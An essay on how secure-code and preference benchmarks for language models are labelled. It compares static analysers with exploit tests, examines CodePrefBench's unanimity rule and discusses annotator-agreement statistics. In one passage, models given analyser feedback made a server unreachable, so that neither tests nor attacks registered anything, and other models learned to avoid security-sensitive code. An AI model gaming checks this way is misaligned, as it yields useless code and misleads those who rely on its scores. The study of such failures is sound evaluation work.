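*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compares two static analysers, Semgrep and CodeQL, with human-validated labels for 1,080 model-written programs. By those labels, 61% of the programs were secure. Semgrep classified 60% as secure and CodeQL 80%. Semgrep's total was within one percentage point of the human one, but its verdicts on individual programs matched the human labels only 65% of the time. CodeQL's matched 61% of the time, the same rate a tool would get by calling every program secure. These figures imply that about 72% of the programs Semgrep passed were secure, and about 64% of those CodeQL passed.

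Other comparisons also found large differences between tools. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025), CodeQL gave security scores of nearly 100% both to unmodified models and to every technique for making models write safer code. Two other scanners, Bearer and Bandit, gave lower scores. *PurpCode* (2025) found that, on CyberSecEval tasks, Amazon's CodeGuru identified 11 of 25 critical CWEs and CodeQL identified 4. A program can therefore count as secure or insecure depending on which scanner the benchmark uses.

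Published error rates may not be enough to decide which tool to trust. Hermann and colleagues surveyed 246 static security analysers and found that most cover a small set of well-known weaknesses. Developers usually evaluated their analysers on small benchmarks of their own, and the vulnerabilities the analysers detected were rarely exploitable.

### What "secure" means in CodePrefBench

In a CodePrefBench security pair, the "vulnerable" program is an original from CyberSecEval that matched a rule in the static analysers, and the "secure" program is GPT-4o's rewrite, which the same analysers no longer flag. Liu and colleagues describe no attack on either program and no test of whether the rewrite still works.

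Rewriting code to remove an alert makes the absence of an alert weaker evidence, because the rewrite can remove the pattern but leave the weakness. Lunghi and colleagues tested this with FDSP, an existing method in which a model reads Bandit's report and repairs the program until Bandit reports nothing. They ran two analysers on the results and had a language model judge whether each program was really exploitable. The table shows the percentage of RiskyPy tasks that met each standard without FDSP and with it:

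| Model | Working and unflagged | Working and judged secure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 17.8 → 45.2 | 31.5 → 27.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.2 → 47.0 | 34.7 → 30.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 10.0 → 53.9 | 52.5 → 66.2 |

All three models improved greatly when scored by the analysers, but only DeepSeek improved when scored by the judge. The other two declined slightly, which could be chance. Four methods that use analyser feedback were each tested on the three models, giving 12 comparisons. The share of programs that worked and were not flagged rose significantly in all 12, but the share judged both working and secure rose significantly in only two.

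False alarms explain part of the gap. According to the judge, between 39% and 52% of the flagged working programs were already secure, so removing the alert didn't make them safer. The judge's verdicts are also uncertain. Two human experts who labelled 50 of the programs agreed with each other on only 66%, and the judge agreed with each expert on 72% to 74%. Random errors by the judge would make a real improvement look smaller, but would be unlikely to hide gains of nearly 30 points entirely.

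A pair label requires only that the rewrite be safer than the original, so a second weakness that appears in both programs doesn't make the label wrong. If the alert was a false alarm, or if the rewrite only hides the weakness, the pair is a tie. The label is backwards only if GPT-4o introduced a worse weakness than it removed, which is probably rare for small repairs.

Two programs may be equally secure even when judges score highly, because a judge that penalises the same functions as the analyser would pick the unflagged program even if the flagged one were harmless.

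### When the use of the code decides

In the pair that replaces `os.popen` with `subprocess.run`, both programs look up a running process by its number. If an attacker can supply text instead of the number, the shell that `os.popen` uses may run part of that text as a command. The `subprocess.run` version starts the lookup tool directly, so no shell interprets the text.

The label is right if an outsider can supply the number. If the program gets the number from the operating system, an attacker can't manipulate it and the two versions are equally safe. The function's name isn't enough to tell which version is safer either, because `subprocess.run` also uses a shell when `shell=True`. All three developers chose the `os.popen` version. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the pair a tie, but its reason, that both versions would let an attacker inject commands, was wrong.

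The choice between SHA-1 and SHA-256 also depends on the use. Both turn data into a short fingerprint. Researchers have created different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint, so SHA-1 is unsafe for digital signatures, where an attacker could swap one file for the other, and SHA-256 is clearly better. Both are fine for detecting accidental damage to a file, but they are unsuitable for storing passwords because they are so fast that someone who steals the fingerprints can test guesses very quickly. Only SHA-1 works if the program has to match fingerprints that an older system made with SHA-1.

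A rule that matches the name `sha1` can't distinguish these uses. The judge may not be able to either, because the generalised instructions fit both programs. Without more context, the label reflects a sensible default of using SHA-256 unless there is a reason not to.

### Tests that attack the program

An exploit test runs an attack and checks for an observable harmful effect, so it doesn't depend on how the programmer wrote the code. CWEval has 119 tasks in five languages, covering 31 CWEs. Each task has functional tests, plus security tests that check for outcomes such as a run that exceeds its time limit, an invalid memory access or a change to data that should not change. Each task also has a secure solution that passes all the tests and an insecure one that passes the functional tests but fails at least one security test. The two solutions confirm that the weakness is real and that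 a programmer can avoid it without giving up the required behavior.

On these tasks, 81% of GPT-4o's programs worked, but only 50% both worked and passed the security tests. Nearly four in ten of its working programs were therefore insecure. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

CWEval's tasks are small and self-contained. Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A.S.E 2.0*, built CASE-Bench from vulnerabilities in real projects. It has 145 tasks from 51 open-source projects in seven languages. For each task, they removed the vulnerable code from the last version of the project before the fix. The model has to write the missing code from a description that doesn't mention security.

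In one task, the missing code reads the dimensions of a GIF image. The original code didn't check for a width or height of zero, so an image with either could make the program divide by zero. Other image readers in the same project had the check, so a careful programmer could have learned from them that it was needed.

For each program a model writes, CASE-Bench builds the project in an isolated container, runs the functional tests and then replays an attack. The attack counts as successful only if it produces a specified effect, such as a memory error or an action that the user has no permission to perform. Yu and colleagues validated each task's tests and attack on four versions of the missing code:

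| Version | Required result | Tasks that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Original vulnerable code | Functional tests pass, attack succeeds | 145 of 145 |
| Developers' patched code | Functional tests pass, attack fails | 145 of 145 |
| Alternative secure code | Functional tests pass, attack fails | 143 of 145 |
| Deny-all code | Functional tests fail | 145 of 145 |

The vulnerable version confirms that the attack works and that the functional tests don't already check for the weakness. The patched version confirms that a real repair stops the attack. A reviewer wrote the alternative version before seeing the developers' patch, to check that the tests accept other secure solutions and aren't too narrow, as some were in SWE-bench. The deny-all version refuses every request, so it is secure but useless, and the functional tests have to reject it. The team had to strengthen the tests for six tasks before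 they rejected it.

This kind of validation takes a lot of work and limits which vulnerabilities a benchmark can include. Yu and colleagues started with 1,236 vulnerability records, selected 236 candidates and kept 144, one of which yielded two tasks. The most common reasons for rejection were that the old code wouldn't build or the attack didn't reproduce. Rebuilding one historical environment takes several hours of a person's time, whereas running a static analyser on another program takes almost none.

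### Both oracles on the same programs

Yu and colleagues also ran static analysis on CASE-Bench, using CodeQL and a similar tool called Joern. They chose queries for the type of weakness in each task and counted only alarms that involved the newly written code. Six models produced 28,984 programs that passed the functional tests:

| | Attack failed | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No static alarm | 5,138 | 8,778 |
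| Static alarm | 1,901 | 13,167 |

The two oracles disagreed on 36.8% of the programs. Cohen's kappa was 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Measured against the attack results, static analysis had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.60. The programs it missed included some whose bounds checks were off by one.

The precision of 0.87 partly reflects how many of the programs were exploitable (76%). Labelling every program insecure would have matched the attack results 76% of the time, compared with 63% for static analysis. The "secure" labels were less reliable than the "insecure" ones, since the attack succeeded against 63% of the programs with no alarm (8,778 of 13,916).

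That 63% doesn't apply to code in general. The models were given no warning and were writing code in places where a vulnerability had already occurred, so insecure programs were unusually common. If only 10% of programs were exploitable and the analyser made errors at the same rates, about 94% of the unflagged programs would be secure, but only about 20% of the flagged programs would be exploitable.

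The analysers did better on code already known to be vulnerable or patched, missing 17% of the original vulnerable versions and flagging 13% of the patched ones. On the model-written programs, they missed 40% of the exploitable ones and flagged 27% of the ones that resisted the attack. Model-written programs may contain less familiar versions of a weakness, or partial defences that satisfy an analyser's rules.

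The choice of oracle also affects which method looks best. The study compared 13 methods for selecting which parts of a project to show the model. Kendall's tau between the security rankings from static analysis and from attacks was 0.56, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Ignoring ties, the two rankings put about a fifth of the pairs of methods in opposite orders. ProCC-Multi and CodeGuarder did better under static analysis, while ClaudeCode-Ret and Source-sink did better under the attacks. Yu and colleagues suggest that code can score well under static analysis merely by containing defensive patterns. Chance could also account for some of the reordering, because many of the methods had similar scores.

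### What a failed attack leaves open

A successful attack proves that a program is vulnerable, but a program that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to others. For 40 tasks, Yu and colleagues wrote three variants of the original attack, for example with the same input encoded differently. A variant succeeded against 7.3% of the programs that had resisted the original. More variants would probably have broken more programs, but variants of one attack don't test for unrelated weaknesses elsewhere in the code.

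The same limit affects the measured precision of static analysis. Some of the 1,901 programs that triggered an alarm but resisted the attack may have real vulnerabilities that the attack didn't exploit. If so, the precision is higher than 0.87.

Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of research on secure code generation, argue that passing an exploit test is a property of the code, unlike a static label, which is a property of the checker. This slightly overstates the case for exploit tests, because the result also depends on which attack somebody wrote. Still, a successful attack is hard to dispute, while someone has to decide whether a static analyser's alarm matters.

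Static analysis and attacks miss different flaws, so a benchmark maker could use both. For a pair like those in CodePrefBench, the strongest label would require the attack to succeed on one program and fail on the other. Static analysis would then be an additional check on the program that resisted. Using both is practical only when the programs run and somebody has written an attack.

### Scoring security together with function

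A security score can improve when the code gets worse, because an empty program has no vulnerabilities. Lunghi and colleagues saw this when they applied FDSP to BaxBench. The share of DeepSeek's applications that were successfully attacked fell from 32.1% to zero, but the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 2.4%. The model had responded to alerts by changing the address the server listens on, so neither the tests nor the attacks could reach it.

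Lunghi and colleagues also tried a prompt that told models to follow an alert only if it didn't conflict with the task. The models still removed the required network setting in 79 of 83 cases.

Testing function and security on separate benchmarks can also hide such failures. SafeCoder, a training method for safer code, improved security with no loss of function when its developers tested the two separately. When Peng and colleagues tested both on the same tasks, the share of a 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama model's programs that worked fell from 31% to 15% after the training, and the share that were both working and secure fell from 14% to 7%. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to avoid security-sensitive code instead of writing it safely.

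Even measuring security only among the working programs can mislead. Patir and colleagues tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini on CWEval with three kinds of prompt, with these results in per cent:

| Prompt | Working | Secure, among working programs | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.9 | 71.3 | 60.5 |
| With a security reminder | 82.4 | 87.8 | 72.3 |
| With repeated self-criticism | 59.7 | 95.8 | 57.1 |

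Self-criticism gives the highest score in the middle column, but it doesn't produce more usable programs than the ordinary prompt (the difference between 60.5% and 57.1% isn't statistically significant). In one task, the model replaced an encryption method with a more modern one. This is normally a good change, but the result no longer worked with the decryption that the task required.

Functional tests can also catch security checks that are too strict. One CASE-Bench task comes from OpenEMR, a medical records system in which any logged-in user could change a patient's record. Some model-written programs blocked unauthorized changes by requiring administrator rights, but also locked out the clinicians who were supposed to make such changes. A static rule that only tests for a permission check would accept these programs.

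CodePrefBench's 207 rewrites could have similar faults. Simply changing the hash function will often work, but an analyser can't detect whether the change breaks compatibility with stored data. Checking would require functional tests for each pair, but Peng and colleagues point out that CyberSecEval's samples have vague specifications, complex dependencies and no comprehensive tests.

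## What agreement among annotators measures

Tests, instruction counts and scanners can't show which of two working programs a developer would rather use, so Liu and colleagues asked developers to judge the last 145 pairs in CodePrefBench. The developers' agreement is the only evidence that these labels are right, so it matters how often they would have agreed by chance.

### From votes to a label

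To make a human label, a benchmark maker asks several people to choose the better of the same two programs without seeing each other's answers, then combines their votes. With three annotators and no ties allowed, majority rule always produces a label. A unanimity rule produces one only if all three choose the same program, and the benchmark drops the other pairs.

A benchmark can also record how much support each judgment received. *Back to the Future* (Wang and Barr, 2026) uses six collections of code rated by people for readability, none of which requires unanimity. Five give each sample an average or expected rating, and the sixth gives the share of reviewers who called it readable. If reviewers are split on a sample, it stays in the collection with a middling score.

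Whether annotators can declare a tie also affects the result. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, left out the neutral option because people tend to fall back on it. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments which allowed ties, annotators' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the group.

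### Agreement beyond chance

*Raw agreement* is the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer. Two people will agree some of the time by luck, and they will do so more often if both give the same answer to nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

Pₒ is the raw agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator kept the same mix of answers but assigned them at random.

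Suppose two developers look for security differences in 100 program pairs, and each calls 90 of the pairs equal:

| | Second developer: equal | Second developer: different |
|---|---|---|
| **First developer: equal** | 81 | 9 |
| **First developer: different** | 9 | 1 |

Pₒ = (81 + 1) / 100 = 0.82

Pₑ = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

κ = (0.82 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0

The two developers agree on 82% of the pairs, but knowing one developer's answer does not help predict the other's. If each had called only half the pairs equal and they still agreed on 82%, Pₑ, the agreement expected by chance, would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.64.

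*PairPref* (2026) reports an extreme case in which one annotator accepted all 200 item pairs under review and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time but had a kappa of 0. There may have been almost nothing to reject, so the low kappa doesn't mean they were careless. But their agreement is no evidence that both would notice a bad pair. For the same reason, *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) warns against using the usual verbal scale for kappa ("slight" to "almost perfect") when one answer dominates.

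Asking annotators to choose between two programs shown in random order mostly avoids this problem. Each annotator should pick the first program about half the time, so Pₑ is close to 0.5 and kappa is about 2Pₒ − 1. The problem can return if annotators often choose a tie option.

Cohen's kappa is for exactly two annotators. Fleiss' kappa uses the same formula for larger groups, but Pₒ is the average agreement over all pairs of annotators, and Pₑ is calculated from everyone's pooled answers. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), three judges sorted 249 failed submissions by type of fault. For a fault they reported 68% of the time, kappa was 0.61, which implies a raw agreement of 83%. For one they reported 3% of the time, kappa was lower, at 0.55, although the implied raw agreement was 97%.

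Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. *Rating Roulette* (2025) explains its advantages. It works with any number of annotators, tolerates missing votes, and can treat a difference between ratings of 1 and 2 as smaller than one between 1 and 5.

### How three votes gave 145 labels

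Liu and colleagues had 18 developers compare pairs of programs. Two thirds of the developers had a computer science degree, and nearly all had more than two years of programming experience. DeepSeek V2 wrote eight solutions to each of the 309 tasks, and three developers compared the two most dissimilar ones. They could skip a pair if the two solutions were tied. The developers' preferences did not conflict on 145 of the 309 pairs (47%).

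If three people chose between two programs by flipping coins, all three would choose the same one 2 × (1/2)³ = 25% of the time, or on about 77 of the 309 pairs. The developers were unanimous on more pairs than that, but still far from all of them.

A simple model gives an idea of how reliable the labels are. Ignore ties, and suppose that developers in general prefer one program in every pair. Each annotator picks that program with probability p, independently of the others. The share of pairs that survive the unanimity rule is then

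p³ + (1 − p)³.

For this to equal 0.47, p has to be about 0.77. All three annotators would then pick the generally preferred program in 45.7% of the pairs and the other program in 1.2%. So about 97% of the surviving labels, or all but about four of the 145, match the shared preference. If the model holds, requiring unanimity reduces the share of wrong labels from 23% with one annotator to about 3%.

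The 47% unanimity rate also gives an estimate of Fleiss' kappa for all 309 pairs. When three annotators split two to one, only one of the three pairs of annotators agrees. The average agreement is therefore 0.469 + 0.531/3 = 0.646, and with chance agreement (Pₑ) at 0.5, kappa is 0.29. On the 145 pairs that survive, kappa would be 1 even if the developers had chosen at random, because the rule removes every disagreement.

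### What the 97% depends on

The model assumes that all pairs are equally hard to judge, which can't be right. Some code is easy to judge, but most is less clear-cut. For example, Wang and Barr show a compact function that finds the day of the week using a table of month offsets hidden in a string. All five developers who rated it gave it the lowest possible mark for readability.

Suppose instead that some pairs have an obvious winner, which everyone picks, and that annotators choose at random on the rest. To get 145 unanimous pairs, about 90 of the 309 would need an obvious winner. The other 219 would add about 55 more by chance, so 38% of the benchmark's labels would be random. A judge who knew every real preference would match all of the 90 and about half of the 55, for an accuracy of 81%.

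If the annotators vote independently, these two cases are the limits, and any other mix of easy and hard pairs gives a best achievable score between 81% and 97%. Counting the pairs on which all three annotators agree can't narrow this range, but adding annotators could. With five per pair, all five would agree on about 27% of the pairs if the pairs were equally hard, and on about 34% if some had obvious winners and the rest were toss-ups.

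By the same arithmetic, another developer from the same population should score between 76% and 81% on the 145 pairs. Liu and colleagues list no human score for this set because the developers' own votes are the labels. They describe human preference as about as challenging for models as correctness, because the best model reached only 71.7%. But that may be only a few points below what another developer would have scored.

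Annotators' votes can fail to be independent even if nobody confers. If two annotators copied the third, all three would agree on every pair, but each label would be only as good as one person's vote. Shared habits have a weaker version of the same effect. For example, three developers who all skim the instruction and prefer the shorter program will agree more often without being right more often. All three developers did make the same mistake on the correctness pair where they overlooked "lower-case".

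Developers may also have no shared preference. Suppose 77% always prefer the more compact program and 23% always prefer the more explicit one. Three developers chosen at random would be unanimous 47% of the time, and 97% of those unanimous labels would match the majority's preference. The model gives the same numbers for people who share one preference but make mistakes, so "97% correct" may only mean that the label matches the majority's preference. If the two groups were the same size, the label would depend entirely on which annotators were assigned the pair.

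Ties add another uncertainty, because Liu and colleagues don't specify whether they kept pairs with two matching votes and one skip. If they did, some labels rest on only two votes, which would agree by chance half the time. At p = 0.77, about 92% of these labels would match the shared preference. If they dropped these pairs, some of the 164 missing pairs were ties rather than conflicts, and the developers who had a preference agreed more often than the model suggests.

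### How little 145 pairs can settle

Discarding more than half of the pairs also leaves a small benchmark. If a judge's accuracy is a on N pairs, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / N).

At 70% accuracy, the 95% margin of sampling error is plus or minus about 7.5 points for 145 pairs and 3.5 points for the 660 pairs of the correctness set. The plus-or-minus figures beside some of Liu and colleagues' scores show the half credit for undecided answers, not this margin.

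Mistral Large 2 had the highest score for human preference, 71.7%, with a range of roughly 64% to 79%. The scores of DeepSeek V2.5 (69.0%), Llama-3.1-405B (68.3%), Gemini 1.5 Pro (66.6%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (64.8%) are all inside that range. This overlap doesn't prove that two models are equally good. Because the models judged the same pairs, it is better to compare two of them using only the pairs that one got right and the other got wrong.

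Mistral Large 2 got ten more pairs right than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If they differed on 20 pairs, the split was 15 to 5, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. If they differed on 30, the split was 20 to 10, and the chance is about 10%. The published averages don't show how many pairs they differed on, so the order of these two models is uncertain. Wang and Barr handle this problem well for their readability models by repeatedly drawing random samples of the rated code, using the same sample for both models each time, and recording how much the difference varies.

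Larger gaps are more convincing. Mistral Large 2 beat Mistral-7B by 13.4 points, which is more than the margin of error of about 11 points for a difference between two separate sets of 145 pairs. The effect of Liu and colleagues' training method on this set is harder to judge. They report a relative improvement of up to 17.7%, a rise from 58.6% to 69.0%, or 15 pairs. That is the largest of the eight changes they measured by applying two versions of the method to four models. The average change was 3.5 points, or five pairs, and one version scored lower than the original model.

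Random labels also make real differences between judges harder to see. If 38% of the labels were random, a 10-point gap between two judges on the other pairs would shrink to about 6 points over the whole set.

The obvious remedy is to label more pairs, but this takes a lot of developer time. The study averaged 23.4 developer-minutes per pair, so labelling its 309 pairs took about 120 hours, or 50 minutes for each label that was kept. Getting 660 unanimous pairs would mean labelling about 1,400, which would take about 550 hours.

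### How much programmers agree about code

The most careful recent measurement is *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (Arvan, De Silva and colleagues, October 2026), in which five professional engineers ranked eight Java methods by how hard they were to understand. Working alone, the engineers all put 13 of the 28 possible pairs in the same order. They contradicted each other on another 13, and some saw ties in the remaining two. Five people ranking at random would all agree on about two pairs.

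The engineers then read each other's reasons anonymously, discussed them and ranked the methods again. By the end they agreed on 21 pairs and conflicted on four. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical, rose from 0.74 to 0.93. Agreement probably rose partly because the engineers understood the methods better and partly because some gave way to the group, so the final votes aren't five independent pieces of evidence. The methods also did very different things, from checking a project's name to computing an angle, while two answers to one task by one model probably differ less in difficulty.

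Mokhova and colleagues found much less agreement on style. They had 73 experts compare 2,944 pairs of Python programs, with three votes on each pair, using a six-point scale from strongly preferring one program to strongly preferring the other. The average gap between two experts was 1.74 points. It was smallest for readability, at 1.49, and largest for how heavily the code was commented, at 1.93.

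If people chose all six answers equally often and at random, the average gap would be 1.94, so the experts agreed about comments barely more than they would have by chance. Even the readability figure isn't clear evidence of agreement, because people who avoided the two extreme answers and chose at random among the other four would have an average gap of only 1.25. Mokhova and colleagues deliberately report no agreement statistic. They picked qualities on which they expected tastes to differ, and they argue that looking for one right answer makes no sense for such qualities.

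Agreement can be higher when people see what the code does. *BigCodeArena* lets users run both programs before they vote, because people often misjudge code they have only read. In *ComUICoder* (2026), five web developers compared generated web pages, with a tie option, and reached an alpha of 0.88. A broken page is easy to recognise, whereas CodePrefBench's developers compared the text of two programs. Nine developers who rated restructured code for *Automated Extract Method Refactoring with Open-Source LLMs* (2025) reached only fair to moderate agreement.

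Background seems to matter as well. In *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024), developers of mixed experience rated model-written Java code, and alpha was only 0.14 overall, 0.04 among beginners and 0.16 among advanced developers. The researchers still used majority votes, which labelled 93 samples readable and 16 unreadable. The dominance of one answer may partly explain the low alpha. The same group then studied developers with similar backgrounds. *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024) reports an agreement of 0.78 on readability, but suggests that such agreement may be possible only within one company or among people with similar views on coding. CodePrefBench's 18 developers belonged to one team, so another team might have produced somewhat different labels.

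Some published figures are higher because researchers removed disagreements before they measured agreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.90 for preferences between answers to coding questions, using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more. Each pair of answers had three to five annotators. The researchers kept the three votes that agreed most and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. If five people chose between two programs by flipping coins, at least three would always agree. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), the kappa for helpfulness was 0.47 at first and 0.71 after similar filtering and extra human review. The review may have produced better ratings, but the filtering alone would have raised the figure.

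The solution is to calculate agreement on all the votes, before any filtering. *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026) does this with Krippendorff's alpha and argues that the result shows more realistically how consistently people can apply a set of criteria. For CodePrefBench, this approach would require publishing all three votes on each of the 309 pairs.

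## What is lost when agreement is the only standard

Publishing every vote would show how much CodePrefBench's developers agreed, but not whether they had overlooked something or whether other developers would choose differently. A hard case makes these gaps easier to see. The task gives a list of whole numbers in which every number occurs exactly twice, except for one that occurs once, and asks for that one. Both of these programs are correct:

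```python
# Program E
from functools import reduce
from operator import xor

def find_single(nums):
    return reduce(xor, nums)

# Program F
def find_single(nums):
    """Return the number that occurs only once."""
    counts = {}
    for n in nums:
        counts[n] = counts.get(n, 0) + 1
    for n, count in counts.items():
        if count == 1:
            return n
```

Program E combines all the numbers with XOR, an operation that compares binary digits and gives 1 where they differ. Any number XORed with itself gives zero, so the pairs cancel and the single number remains. Program F counts how often each number appears and returns the one that appears once.

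Suppose three people vote. A novice chooses F because she can't see why E works. A maintainer also chooses F, because E gives a wrong answer without warning if some number ever occurs three times. A contest programmer chooses E because it is quicker to type and doesn't store a table of counts. All three have sensible reasons, but a unanimity rule would discard the pair.

### Nothing outside the vote can correct it

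When a benchmark has an oracle, researchers can find out how often developers are wrong. Liu and colleagues had three developers vote on each pair in the oracle-labelled sets as well, and scored the majority vote at 84.9% for correctness, 74.9% for efficiency and 59.7% for security. Those scores include half credit for undecided pairs. Without it, the results are:

| Criterion | Right | Undecided | Wrong | Wrong, among decided pairs |
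|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 7% |
| Efficiency | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 22% |
| Security | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 13% |

The security figure in the last column is based on only about seven wrong decisions, compared with about 70 for efficiency. The developers' confidence ratings were little help in identifying these errors. None reported low confidence on any of the three criteria, although "very high" confidence was rarer for efficiency (11%) than for correctness (32%).

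Nobody can add a row for the 145 preference pairs, because the votes themselves define the correct answers. On matters of taste, the votes can't be wrong. If developers would rather use F, then F is the preferred program, and no test could show otherwise. But votes also depend on beliefs about facts. If the novice rejects E because she thinks it fails on negative numbers, she is mistaken, and a test would show it. The three developers who overlooked the words "lower-case" would have unanimously labelled the wrong program as better if that pair had been in the preference set.

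The developers' labels can be partly checked, because 148 of the 309 tasks they saw came from BigCodeBench-Hard, and BigCodeBench's tasks have unit tests. Running those tests on both programs would reveal any pair in which the developers unanimously chose a program that fails over one that passes. Such a label might still record what they wanted at a glance, but it would be a poor guide for anyone who needs working code. The tests can't show whether E or F is better, since both pass.

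### Disagreement can be information

Research on language data suggests that people can disagree without any of them being wrong, but a unanimity rule treats a split vote as a failure to find the answer. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski asked people whether one sentence follows from another, and found that many disagreements persisted when they collected more ratings or varied the context. In 2022 Barbara Plank proposed the term *human label variation* for cases like these, where more than one answer is reasonable.

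Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two collections of paired chatbot answers. MultiPref has four annotators per pair and HelpSteer2 has three to five. After setting aside pairs on which everyone was nearly indifferent, the researchers found conflicting preferences on 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. They then read samples of the conflicts and sorted them by cause. A conflict can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%:

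| Cause (selection) | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |

The researchers attribute most disagreement to individual taste, not careless annotation. Sorting the disagreements by cause also required judgment, and three of the researchers agreed only moderately on it (kappa was just under 0.6). Still, errors in the answers account for a small part of the disagreements.

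Discarding disagreement also affects models trained on the labels. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's combined scores, which don't show where annotators disagreed. On pairs where annotators agreed, the model scored one answer an average of 1.57 points above the other. On pairs where annotators strongly preferred opposite answers, the average gap was still 1.34 points. A model trained with these rewards would learn to favor one group's preferences almost as strongly as if everyone agreed.

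These were general conversations, but programmers have similar reasons to differ. Mokhova and colleagues surveyed 25 programmers about comments, modularity, readability and algorithmic complexity, and the programmers said that the importance of each depends on the project and the employer's requirements. In one pair from the main study, both programs compute Fibonacci numbers in the same way, but one has many more comments. On a scale from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second), three experts rated the pair 5, 1 and 1. Disagreements about efficiency sometimes came from unstated assumptions, such as whether to compare programs on a typical input or the worst one.

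Dropping such pairs makes practical sense, because an accuracy score needs one right answer and a contested pair doesn't have one. But the score then covers only the choices on which people readily agree, which in CodePrefBench were fewer than half of the pairs that developers saw. Somebody who uses a judge to choose between programs will also meet pairs like E and F, and the benchmark doesn't measure how the judge will handle them.

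Asking the same people again after a few weeks would help to separate taste from guesswork. If the contest programmer chooses E both times, he probably has a stable preference. If he switches, his first vote was probably close to a guess. Asking voters for their reasons also helps. *BigCodeArena* lets them rate correctness, efficiency, maintainability and other qualities separately, which can show that people who split on the overall vote agree about the qualities but disagree about their importance.

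### Votes for presentation

Program F has a docstring, a line of text that explains the function, and E has none. Some developers may have voted for F because of that line. CodePrefBench avoids this problem in its oracle-labelled sets by removing comments, but it keeps them in the preference set. That choice is defensible because comments can be part of what a developer wants, but the labels can't show whether developers preferred a program for its code or for its description.

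A description can also mislead. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) asked programmers to judge whether postconditions, statements that should be true after a function has run, were correct. Some postconditions had a comment that matched them exactly, some had one that left something out, and some had none. Incomplete comments significantly reduced accuracy compared with exact ones, cutting the odds of a right answer by 42%. Accuracy was also lower with incomplete comments than with none (54.3% against 62.7%), although the study calls this difference only anecdotal. Yet programmers felt significantly more confident with an incomplete comment than with none, and their confidence had no significant relationship with being right.

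The experiment used single statements, not pairs of programs, so it doesn't measure how many votes a program would gain from a misleading comment. It does suggest that asking annotators how sure they are won't identify the votes that presentation has influenced.

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), an older study of whole answers, participants compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with human answers from Stack Overflow. They often missed errors in ChatGPT's answers, especially when checking would have required running code or reading long documentation. In interviews, they said the polite language, textbook style and thoroughness made ChatGPT's answers convincing. They still preferred the human answers 65% of the time, partly because they found them more concise.

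Mittal and colleagues had a language model compare the two answers in each pair on features such as clarity, error handling and amount of explanation. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature counted in developers' choices and in those of judging models. In chat, developers leaned towards shorter explanations of code, while the models leaned towards longer ones. This is a correlation, and shorter explanations may come with better code. Still, replacing human votes with a model's would probably change the effect of presentation rather than remove it.

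DynaCF tests reward models by changing only the surface of an answer, and the same test would work on people. A researcher could add a matching docstring to E, show the pair to new voters and count how many more choose E. If many more do, the original label partly reflected the docstring, and the benchmark maker can decide whether docstrings belong in the criterion.

### One pool of people, at one time

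Suppose that F is the choice of 90% of novices, 80% of maintainers and 20% of contest programmers. The share of a mixed group that prefers F is

q = 0.9 × (share of novices) + 0.8 × (share of maintainers) + 0.2 × (share of contest programmers).

With equal numbers of each, q is 63%. If eight in ten are maintainers and the others are evenly split, it rises to 75%. If eight in ten are contest programmers, it falls to 33%, and E gets the label "better" although nobody has changed their mind. These percentages are invented, but the labels in any benchmark that recruits from one company, website or university also depend on the mix of people it recruits.

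Preferences can also change with the language and its tools. Python 3.6 introduced f-strings, a compact way of inserting values into text, in 2016. A 2015 vote between two older ways of formatting text is therefore weak evidence of what a developer would choose today.

If a different group of developers labels the same pairs of programs in 2027 and gives different answers, researchers might not be able to tell whether tastes have changed or the two groups just have different tastes. Tests also go out of date, for instance when a new version of a library breaks them, but researchers can trace the cause in a way they can't with developers' judgments. They can keep the old version in a container, rerun the test to get the old result, and then find out exactly which change altered it.

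Repeating the vote also costs money. Liu and colleagues estimated that three developers' judgments cost $6.10 per pair at California's minimum wage, which is far below what most experienced developers earn. A benchmark maker can reduce the need for repetition by recording each voter's experience and type of work. Anyone can then recalculate q for a different mix of novices, maintainers and contest programmers, provided each group cast enough votes.

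### Arenas replace unanimity with many votes

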